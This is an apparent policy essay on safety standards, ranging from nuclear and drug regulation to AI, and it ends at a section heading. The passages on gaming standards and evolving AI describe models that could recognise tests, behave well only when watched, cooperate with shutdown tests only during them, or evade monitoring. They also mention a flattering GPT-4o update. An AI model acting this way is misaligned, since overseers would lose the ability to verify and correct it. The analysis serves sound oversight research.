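The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that in July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the model but drop ALARA. Facilities would instead have to take specified precautions that become stricter as workers' doses approach the limits. McDermott reports that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the limits would not change. But the proposal would let workers exceed some annual limits if they stayed within a multi-year limit, and it would allow case-by-case exceptions to the limits for the public.

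The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* objects that the NRC confirmed the science behind ALARA while removing the rule. The two decisions are compatible, since a very small risk may not be worth the cost of reducing it. But ALARA already allowed for that, because it required only reasonable efforts. The NRC gave this reason in 2021 when it rejected petitions to abandon ALARA.

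The NRC estimates that the change would save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, although it could not quantify every benefit. By comparison, the estimated price of adding two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia had reached $25 billion by 2020. ALARA therefore seems to account for very little of the cost of nuclear power, unless dropping it makes new designs much cheaper.

The order gave the NRC 18 months to finish revising its regulations, according to the agency's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, so the deadline passed in November 2026. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), dated 1 September, gives expected dates of 17 February 2027 for the final radiation rule and 26 February for new rules on reactor licensing and siting. The agency had already finished smaller changes to hearings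 and fees. In March 2026 it introduced Part 53, a licensing framework for any type of reactor. It lets designers use risk analysis to determine their safety requirements, whereas older rules assumed a water-cooled reactor (Nuclear Engineering International, 2026).

The timeline also shows how slowly a regulator can update the standards it cites. The NRC expected to adopt a 2018 IEEE standard in October 2026 and the 2023 edition of ASME's boiler code in January 2027.

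### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects, often missing or shortened limbs, in more than 10,000 babies before the company withdrew it in late 1961. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), repeatedly refused to approve the drug because the evidence of its safety was inadequate. Some American women received samples from their doctors, but it harmed far fewer babies there than in Germany.

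Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver–Harris Amendments. A 1938 law had required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but let them sell it if the FDA did not object in time. The amendments required the FDA's approval and "substantial evidence", from well-controlled studies, that the drug worked.

Thalidomide is a strong argument for checking safety before sale, but Kelsey blocked it using the 1938 law. The efficacy requirement addressed a different problem. Patients waste money on useless drugs and may miss treatments that would help them.

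### How many new drugs the law prevented

In 1973, Peltzman estimated the cost of the efficacy requirement. Using data from before 1962, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 40 new drugs a year without the law. They actually introduced about 16 a year after 1962. He also argued that ineffective drugs had cost patients little before the law, because doctors soon stopped prescribing them. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on medicines.

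Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and that thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. A simple count of new drugs also gives a minor variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough.

Britain is a useful comparison because it did not require proof of efficacy in the 1960s. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during that decade and about threefold in Britain. If American research productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the American law, then the law roughly halved it, a much smaller effect than the full sixfold decline. But Britain introduced a voluntary safety review after thalidomide, so the British decline may also partly reflect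 regulation.

Peltzman's claim about ineffective drugs is less well supported. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products that it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, and found about 30% of them ineffective. The review doesn't show how much patients spent on the ineffective products, but doctors had evidently not driven them off the market.

Regulators can also reduce delays without accepting weaker evidence. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew as unsafe.

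### Two ways a regulator can be wrong

A regulator can approve a harmful product or block a useful one. Suppose a product would bring a benefit B if it is safe and do harm H if it is not, and let P be the probability that it is harmful. Approving it does more good than harm on average if

P < B / (B + H)

If a product's potential benefit and harm are equally large, the regulator should approve it when it is more likely to be safe than harmful. But officials get much more blame for approving a harmful product than for rejecting a safe one. Newspapers showed thalidomide's victims, but a patient who dies because a drug arrives five years late seems to have died of the disease. If officials give lost benefits only a tenth of their proper weight, they will reject any product with more than a 9% chance of being harmful, when the right threshold is 50%.

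This imbalance is not inevitable. In the late 1980s, AIDS activists drew attention to the victims of delay by protesting at the FDA, and the agency sped up access to experimental drugs. Companies also push for approval, because they profit from sales and may not pay for all the harm their drugs cause.

With AI, blocking a useful product may sometimes be a more visible mistake than allowing a harmful one. A developer that cannot release a model knows roughly what it has lost and can complain to legislators, but people who suffer gradual harm may never trace it to a particular model.

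### What the precautionary principle requires

The precautionary principle is a guide to how governments should act when they suspect a danger but cannot prove it. Its best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992 to protect the environment. Where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This version is fairly modest, because it rules out one excuse for delay but does not require a ban, and the measures still have to be worth their cost.

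Müller and colleagues go well beyond this wording when they apply the principle to AI that can evolve. They argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. The most pessimistic expert would then determine the policy, however unlikely other experts think the danger is.

Boudry objects that the precautionary principle is biased against new technology, and may even be incoherent, because blocking a technology also has risks. A rule against every serious risk would forbid both building reactors and burning coal in their place. This objection applies to the worst-case version of the principle, but mostly not to the Rio wording, which takes costs into account.

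### Checking Boudry's examples

Boudry says that excessive caution about nuclear power has caused billions of tons of avoidable emissions and tens of thousands of deaths from air pollution. These numbers are plausible. Coal power emits roughly 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide per terawatt-hour, so replacing 2,200 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity, less than the world's reactors generate in a year, with coal would add about 2 billion tonnes. At 24.5 deaths per terawatt-hour, it would also kill about 54,000 people. *Prevented mortality and greenhouse gas emissions from historical and projected nuclear power* estimates that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that coal and gas would otherwise have generated all of that electricity.

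It is harder to show that precaution was the reason reactors weren't built, because high costs, poor management and slower growth in demand also stopped them. Boudry adds that all this was to avoid trivial amounts of radiation. That is fair for routine operation, but many opponents worried mainly about accidents and waste.

His example from modified crops is Golden Rice, which contains a substance the body turns into vitamin A. He says "the ban" on it led to tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth. No single ban existed, and the rice was not ready for most of the period. The first version, from 2000, contained too little of the substance, and a later one yielded poorly in field trials. The Philippines approved planting in 2021, but a court stopped it in 2024. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that delay had led to the loss of about 1.4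 million years of life in India, but they treated the rice as available from the early 2000s. Opposition to the rice probably did serious harm, but nobody can say reliably how much.

Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots during the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry says that the UK did too, but Britain kept using the vaccine and offered younger adults alternatives.

### When the harm is irreversible

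The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a narrower rule for catastrophes. If nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes and the worst would be catastrophic, he thinks governments may reasonably choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks they should still consider the precaution's drawbacks and whether it could cause a catastrophe of its own. Boudry is sympathetic to this rule. He grants that if the experts who fear a catastrophe are right, even "permanent bliss or immortality" would not justify risking civilisation. He therefore disagrees with Müller and colleagues mostly about whether those fears are well founded.

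The philosopher Huw Price (2023) offers a less extreme rule in *Big Bang, Low Bar*: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. The rule requires people to take a small chance of catastrophe seriously without treating it as certain.

In their work on the precautionary principle, Nassim Taleb and colleagues distinguish local harm from irreversible ruin that spreads everywhere. If humanity takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times, its chance of surviving is 37%. They think ordinary risk management can handle nuclear power but not genetically modified crops, and they defend this use of the principle in *Response to review by Trevor Charles re* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). Most crop scientists would reject that classification, since farmers can usually stop planting a crop that causes problems. The distinction is more useful for AI. OpenAI withdrew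 its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, but no company can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied, or a program that copies itself.

Caution can also cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug. But society can respond to such deaths by approving drugs faster, whereas it could not correct its policy after a collapse.

Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. If it is safe, releasing it now is worth 100 units, and releasing it after a perfect test that takes a year is worth 95. A dangerous system causes 20 units of harm if its developer can withdraw it, and 1,000 if nobody can.

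| Choice | Average value if the harm is reversible | Average value if the harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 94 | 45 |
| Test first, and release if safe | 90 | 90 |
| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Releasing the system and correcting mistakes is slightly better than testing first when the harm is reversible, but much worse when it is irreversible. A permanent ban is the worst choice in both cases, because it gives up the benefits even if the system turns out to be safe.

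A test that misses 40% of dangerous systems is still worth using when the irreversible harm is 1,000. But if the harm is 10,000, releasing a system that passes that test is worse than never releasing it. At that level of harm, testing is better than a ban only if the test misses fewer than about 18% of dangerous systems.

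## Whether the safety of AI can be written into a standard

A test before release can prevent irreversible harm only if it catches most of the dangerous systems. This is harder for AI than for boilers or aircraft because AI has a wider range of uses, its makers understand it less well, it changes faster, and people can copy it almost for free.

### Four differences from earlier technologies

Boudry and Friederich expect regulation to help keep AI safe, but they concede that AI's generality makes it harder to regulate than a reactor. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on a few known accidents, such as a loss of coolant that melts the core. Governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by watching the plants that enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium. AI, by contrast, could concentrate power in a few hands, take over computers and energy supplies, help someone make a biological weapon,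 or do harm in a way nobody has thought of.

Boudry and Friederich reply that many testers and regulators will examine a widely used general system against many criteria. This is a fair reason to doubt that AI will become selfish, which is their subject, but a weaker reason to expect it to be safe, because all those testers may overlook the same danger. Still, a standard doesn't have to cover every danger. A committee could write one that covers only biological weapons, just as American regulators wrote separate standards for different parts of a car.

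Boudry and Friederich also concede that AI is opaque. The failure calculations that aircraft designers use don't work for a neural network, which consists of billions of learned numbers. But they point out that plant breeders still bombard crops with radiation, without knowing which genes will change, and keep the plants that turn out well. A standard for AI could likewise require tests of behaviour and ignore the inner workings. This is safe enough for crops because food scientists know which poisons to look for, and crops don't behave differently in a laboratory, as an AI model might. Opacity also makes AI's generality a bigger problem, because without a theory of how a model will behave in new situations, testers have to try far more of them.

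Standards committees are slow compared with AI developers. ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, according to Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* A committee that started when GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and took 36 months would have published in March 2026. AI progress has also accelerated. The best capability scores have grown 90% faster since April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The time it takes to write a standard matters less if the standard sets a result or a procedure. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, for example, has applied to several generations of aircraft because it doesn't depend on how they work. A standard could also require developers to pass the current version of a test that a faster organisation maintains.

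Easy copying can help or harm safety, depending on who holds the model. If a developer runs it on its own servers, one correction reaches every user at once, which is much faster than a car recall. OpenAI did this when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the safeguards away. A standard for open-weight models would therefore have to apply before publication, and testers would have to remove the safeguards to see what the model can do without them. Even then, better training methods might later make the model more capable than it was when they tested it.

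### What standards experts told two Oxford researchers

Roberts and Ziosi, of the University of Oxford, interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, focusing on harmful bias in large language models. They included people who use standards and people from rival organisations, because those who write standards have an interest in writing more. One interviewee said that to some standards writers, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

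Most interviewees thought international standards could help, but said few companies use the existing ones for AI. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that Anthropic and others have begun to use. Companies also receive overlapping guidance from industry groups and government institutes, and interviewees described a general feeling of being overwhelmed. Certifying a model is difficult because its developer keeps changing it, so the certificate may soon lose its value. Some interviewees thought certifying the company might be better.

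Many also doubted that technical committees should settle questions of value. For example, under the American "four-fifths rule", a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If a company interviews 50% of the men who apply, it should interview at least 40% of the women. One interviewee said that a system following this rule would be illegal in the UK. An international committee cannot resolve such a conflict by measuring bias more accurately.

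Some large technology companies pay experts to work on standards full-time, while charities, small firms and poorer countries struggle to attend meetings. Interviewees said that OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were still largely absent. Cihon had noted the same of the leading laboratories in 2019. Attempts to include more people sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that a committee had nearly settled. ISO and IEC have faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI, and easier for companies to capture because drafts receive less scrutiny.

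They conclude that bodies such as ISO should write process and management standards for "trailing-edge" problems, which people already understand fairly well, and should not try to standardise the frontier. Faster organisations, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, would write the detailed tests. For instance, an ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate its model in a certain way, and MLCommons could supply the benchmark.

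This division of labour makes sense for bias but is less comforting for catastrophic risks, which are mostly at the leading edge. Protection against those risks would depend on organisations without ISO's consensus procedures, some of which include the companies whose models they test. But fairness is unusually hard to agree on. Hardly anyone thinks a chatbot should help people make nerve gas, so a committee might agree more easily on a test for that. Roberts and Ziosi say their case isn't meant to represent every problem in AI.

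### A test score, a process or a safety case

The simplest standard for AI would be a test with a pass mark. An inspector only has to compare two numbers, and a developer can't easily dispute the result. But a test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum. Understanding AI describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, a model that gives correct answers can't score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. In the same way, every new model could pass a safety test even if some were much more dangerous than others.

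A standard that requires a process lasts longer because it doesn't depend on what current models can do. It might require a company to have outsiders attack its model before release, keep a record of known hazards, and report regularly on how the company works. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. An auditor can check all of these without understanding the model's inner workings, but meeting a process standard doesn't guarantee a safe product.

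*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. The developer has to make this argument. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and British law has required them for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

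In an example that Feakins and colleagues give for a frontier model, the main claim is that the system will not have a catastrophic impact. Below that claim, they list two ways it could be false: the model might help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, or it might only pretend to share its developers' aims. For each danger, the developer describes its precautions during development, at release and afterwards, and cites evidence that they work.

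In the weapons branch, the developer might first admit that it can't remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data. It then trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Because that training is imperfect, the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before answering. Someone with the authority to stop the release then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A critic can challenge any of these steps but would have much less to examine in a single score.

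Most AI safety cases so far don't meet this standard, according to Feakins and colleagues. Developers tend to write them after building the model and to argue that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft makers also test their products, but they rely mainly on engineering decisions made throughout development. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case at the beginning of a project and update it until they retire the system. This is good advice, but developers can follow it only so far because models are opaque. Developers have little theory connecting a model's design to its behaviour, which is partly why they rely on tests.

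A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that justifies a decision someone has already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious design faults, partly because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe.

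Independent reviewers can reduce this danger if they see the evidence, but the public may still have to trust their judgement. The research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. A safety case for a frontier model would probably contain many of the same secrets.

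### Passing the test without being safe

Gaming a standard means passing the test without having the property the test is meant to measure. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars. Their software detected the laboratory test from signals such as the car's speed and the position of the steering wheel. It turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide before admitting the deception in 2015.

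The official test measured emissions accurately, but its conditions were predictable. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by attaching portable equipment to the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The European Union has since added road tests to its laboratory tests.

AI developers can get misleading scores without intending to cheat. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems, came from public projects whose solutions were already online. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. If a model can solve half of new problems but has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark, it will score 65%. Faulty tests lower the score, so the score alone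 doesn't show how good the model is.

Fresh, secret questions would help prevent memorisation. Although a standard has to be public, its test questions can stay secret, just as a driving examiner can publish the skills a learner needs without revealing the route. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions, though, so someone independent would have to check them.

A model that recognises a test for itself is harder to deal with. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect the test, but a capable model might learn to do so without anyone intending it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. Testers can catch frequent and fairly harmless faults by watching models in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did with cars, but the evidence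 of a catastrophic fault would come too late. A fixed test also becomes less reliable over time if later models inherit the ability to pass it without being safe, as in the earlier example based on the Price equation.

### Thresholds for AI that could evolve

Rana and Singh propose a standard that depends less on predicting behaviour. They accept Müller and colleagues' warning about AI that evolves outside human control, but say regulators can't act on it without a repeatable way to identify such systems. An assessor would examine the model together with its tools, memory and surroundings, and look for five properties. Applied to the Darwin Gödel Machine, the self-rewriting coding agent described earlier, and to an ordinary chatbot, the assessment might look like this:

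| Property | Darwin Gödel Machine | Chatbot that can browse the web |
|---|---|---|
| Creates copies or new instances by itself | Yes, inside the experiment | No, its operator starts them |
| Passes changes on | Yes, in the agents' code | Partly, through saved memories |
| Has a source of variation | Yes, agents rewrite their code | Mostly its developers' changes |
| Faces selection pressure | Yes, from benchmark scores | Yes, from users and sales |
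| Can act on the outside world | Very little | Yes, within limits |

The Darwin Gödel Machine has almost everything it needs to evolve but is isolated, while the chatbot can reach the outside world but doesn't reproduce. Rana and Singh don't say how many of the properties, or how much of each, should trigger controls. A regulator would have to decide, and couldn't just count the properties, because nearly every commercial AI system faces selection pressure.

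Their conditions for release are more definite. An agent must not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. It must run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, and each variant must carry a revocable digital signature. The developer must also have independent records of the agent's riskiest actions and show, in tests chosen beforehand, that people can still correct the agent and shut it down in unfamiliar conditions. Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact agents to keep "lineage records" of changes to prompts, memories, tools and models, much as breeders keep pedigrees.

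An inspector can check most of these conditions, such as whether an agent has a payment account or permission to start new servers, without knowing how its neural network works. The shutdown tests are easier to cheat, because an agent that recognises a test could cooperate only during it. Open weights also make the conditions harder to enforce, because a criminal who modifies a downloaded model won't keep lineage records, and revoking a signature stops a program only on computers that check signatures. The thresholds are therefore most useful for companies that want to comply, and for preventing accidents.

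### A limit based on perplexity

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people, may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in an identically titled short commentary on the OpenAI essay, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

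The proposed yardstick is more precise. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it in shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability for each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

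perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

If a model gives the correct tokens in a four-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, its perplexity is about 2.8. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.04 for the weaker model and 0.69 for the better one.

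OpenAI's own models have covered much of that distance. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports the company's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Loss may also be a better basis for a limit than computing power. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a commentator from METR who prefers it because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

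Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he had three objections to using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards it for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures he used for OpenAI's models, with an overall capability score calculated by Anthropic:

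| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that he thinks a developer could, with almost no effort or expense, change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage, and Kaplan says there is evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability,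 its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

The formula for perplexity would make crude gaming easy. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. Auditors would notice this trick, but a company might find subtler ones, and some changes to training could be hard to classify as gaming or ordinary research.

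Larsen and colleagues also worry that during a pause, developers could keep discovering better training methods without using them on their largest models, then advance very quickly once someone relaxed or broke the limit. They would therefore restrict that research too, though this restriction would be harder to enforce than a numerical limit.

Kaplan is right that a limit on loss would be incomplete, but an incomplete limit could still slow development. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares open-weight models whose pretraining was equally good, and finds that their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models follow the same pattern, which Ivanov isn't sure they do, a perplexity limit could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Companies under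 a limit would also put more effort into the later stages of training.

Perplexity also doesn't measure safety. Someone would have to judge a company's safeguards to decide whether it may pass a limit, which again calls for tests, required processes or a safety case. Altman and Brockman suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but they don't say how to measure that.

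Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because a concrete number is harder to game than a promise to write a good safety case, and because companies could improve the rule once it existed. Their support depends on a competent third party judging compliance, and Pachocki doesn't name one. The third party's auditors might have to read developers' training code and examine their data, which are among companies' most closely guarded secrets.

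## Who writes AI standards, and what their first legal uses show

Someone would have to set a limit on perplexity, and someone would have to check that developers meet it. Governments already face both problems with their current AI rules. The European Union left the technical details to private standards bodies, while the US federal government has restrained developers without publishing a standard. California and New York mostly hold developers to their own written plans, and China sets numerical pass marks. These regimes are young, but they offer some evidence about whether standards change what developers do and about who benefits.

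### Europe's missing standards

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates people's credit. Before selling such a system, a provider will have to manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, keep technical records, and make sure that the system is appropriately accurate and that people can oversee it. The Act doesn't specify how much accuracy or oversight is enough. Harmonised standards are supposed to do that, and a provider that follows them is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

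For most high-risk uses, providers assess their own products whether or not they follow a standard. But providers of biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, can avoid an outside assessor only by applying harmonised standards or specifications that the Commission writes in place of those standards.

The standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver them by April 2025. The two bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The others are still in development.

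The delay arose partly because the European Commission made its request before legislators had agreed on the Act's final text. The Commission told the EU's Ombudsman in February 2026 that a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts a year earlier and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together. The committee couldn't simply adopt the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard, because the Commission judged that it treats "risk" differently from the Act. ISO's standard is largely about risks to an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights.

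Legislators then postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, and one of the official reasons was that the voluntary standards were missing. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in May 2026, moved the deadline for uses such as hiring and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved the deadline from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

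This gives companies that dislike a law a reason to slow down the committee that writes its standards. There is little public evidence that any company did so here, though such evidence would be hard to find because the drafting is secret. The Commission originally proposed linking the new start dates to the completion of the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates, which leaves companies less to gain from further delay. The Commission could also write the missing specifications itself, but it told the Ombudsman it had no plans to do so unless the finished standards proved inadequate.

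### A code in place of a standard

The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It relies instead on a code of practice from July 2025, which independent experts wrote with comments from about a thousand participants. Developers may sign the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act.

A signatory that makes one of the most capable models must publish at least a summary of its safety framework if the public needs it to understand the risks. It must assess dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control before release, usually with outside evaluators, and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer must also assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its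 management, and providing assurance. The people who hold them must have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The code is in effect a process standard, but signing it does not bring a presumption of conformity. The Commission also relies heavily on what developers tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify evaluation results and how much computing power developers use.

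The regime has at least given officials the right to ask questions. Uuk also reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. The Commission can follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. Until it does, nobody will know how far the code constrains a developer that doesn't want to cooperate.

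### American controls without a published standard

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models. The order provided for access up to 30 days before release, under a framework described as voluntary, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had a much longer review period.

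On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), Lawfare argues that these interventions amount to licensing in practice.

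Lawfare is right about the government's power. A developer that has seen a rival lose its best products for 19 days has a strong reason to cooperate with a "voluntary" review. But a normal licence also tells the applicant what it has to prove. AI developers have no published figure comparable to the failure rate that an aircraft manufacturer must stay below. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

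For now, a developer has to show officials its model early, allow for delay and stay on good terms with the government. The episode shows that a government can constrain developers without a technical standard. With a published standard, developers would know the requirements in advance, and outsiders could check whether officials treat companies equally. According to Stan, the government was negotiating something like this in July, with benchmarks and timelines for releasing advanced models and rules on who could use them at home and abroad.

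### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which has to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

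SB 53 doesn't name a standard that developers must meet, so a company could write a fairly undemanding framework and comply with it. The company can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, much as Anthropic dropped its voluntary promise to pause. The law adds a penalty for lying about the framework or breaking it while it is in force.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach but requires incident reports within 72 hours. The bill legislators first passed would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments brought the law closer to California's.

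Both laws would become more demanding if someone wrote a good standard for frontier developers. A company would then have to explain publicly how it used that standard, and critics could point to anything it left out. Critics currently have little to compare a company's framework with.

### China's pass marks

Brookings (2024) describes American standard-setting as industry-led, Europe's as co-regulation and China's as "supervised dual-track". In China, the state issues national standards, while companies and industry associations write others under its supervision. National standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, but those marked GB/T are officially only recommendations.

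A mandatory standard in force since September 2025 specifies how developers' products must label AI-generated content, both visibly and in a file's hidden data. A recommended standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers the security of generative AI services. It grew out of a 2024 technical document that set unusually precise pass marks. A company needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of its model's answers to a sample of 1,000 had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, but no more than 5% of those it should answer.

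The recommended standard that sets these pass marks works much like a licence condition, although it is not itself a law, because companies have to submit a security assessment when they register many public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration of China. Developers have to filter training data, build tests and train their models to refuse certain questions before launch.

Of the regimes described here, China's comes closest to a test that developers must pass before release. The first risk listed in the 2024 document is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state. The list also covers discrimination, commercial violations and unreliable answers. A chatbot could pass and still be capable of helping with a serious cyberattack. China's experience is good evidence that standards can constrain AI, but they do so in the interests of whoever decides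 what the test measures.

### Why companies do much of the drafting

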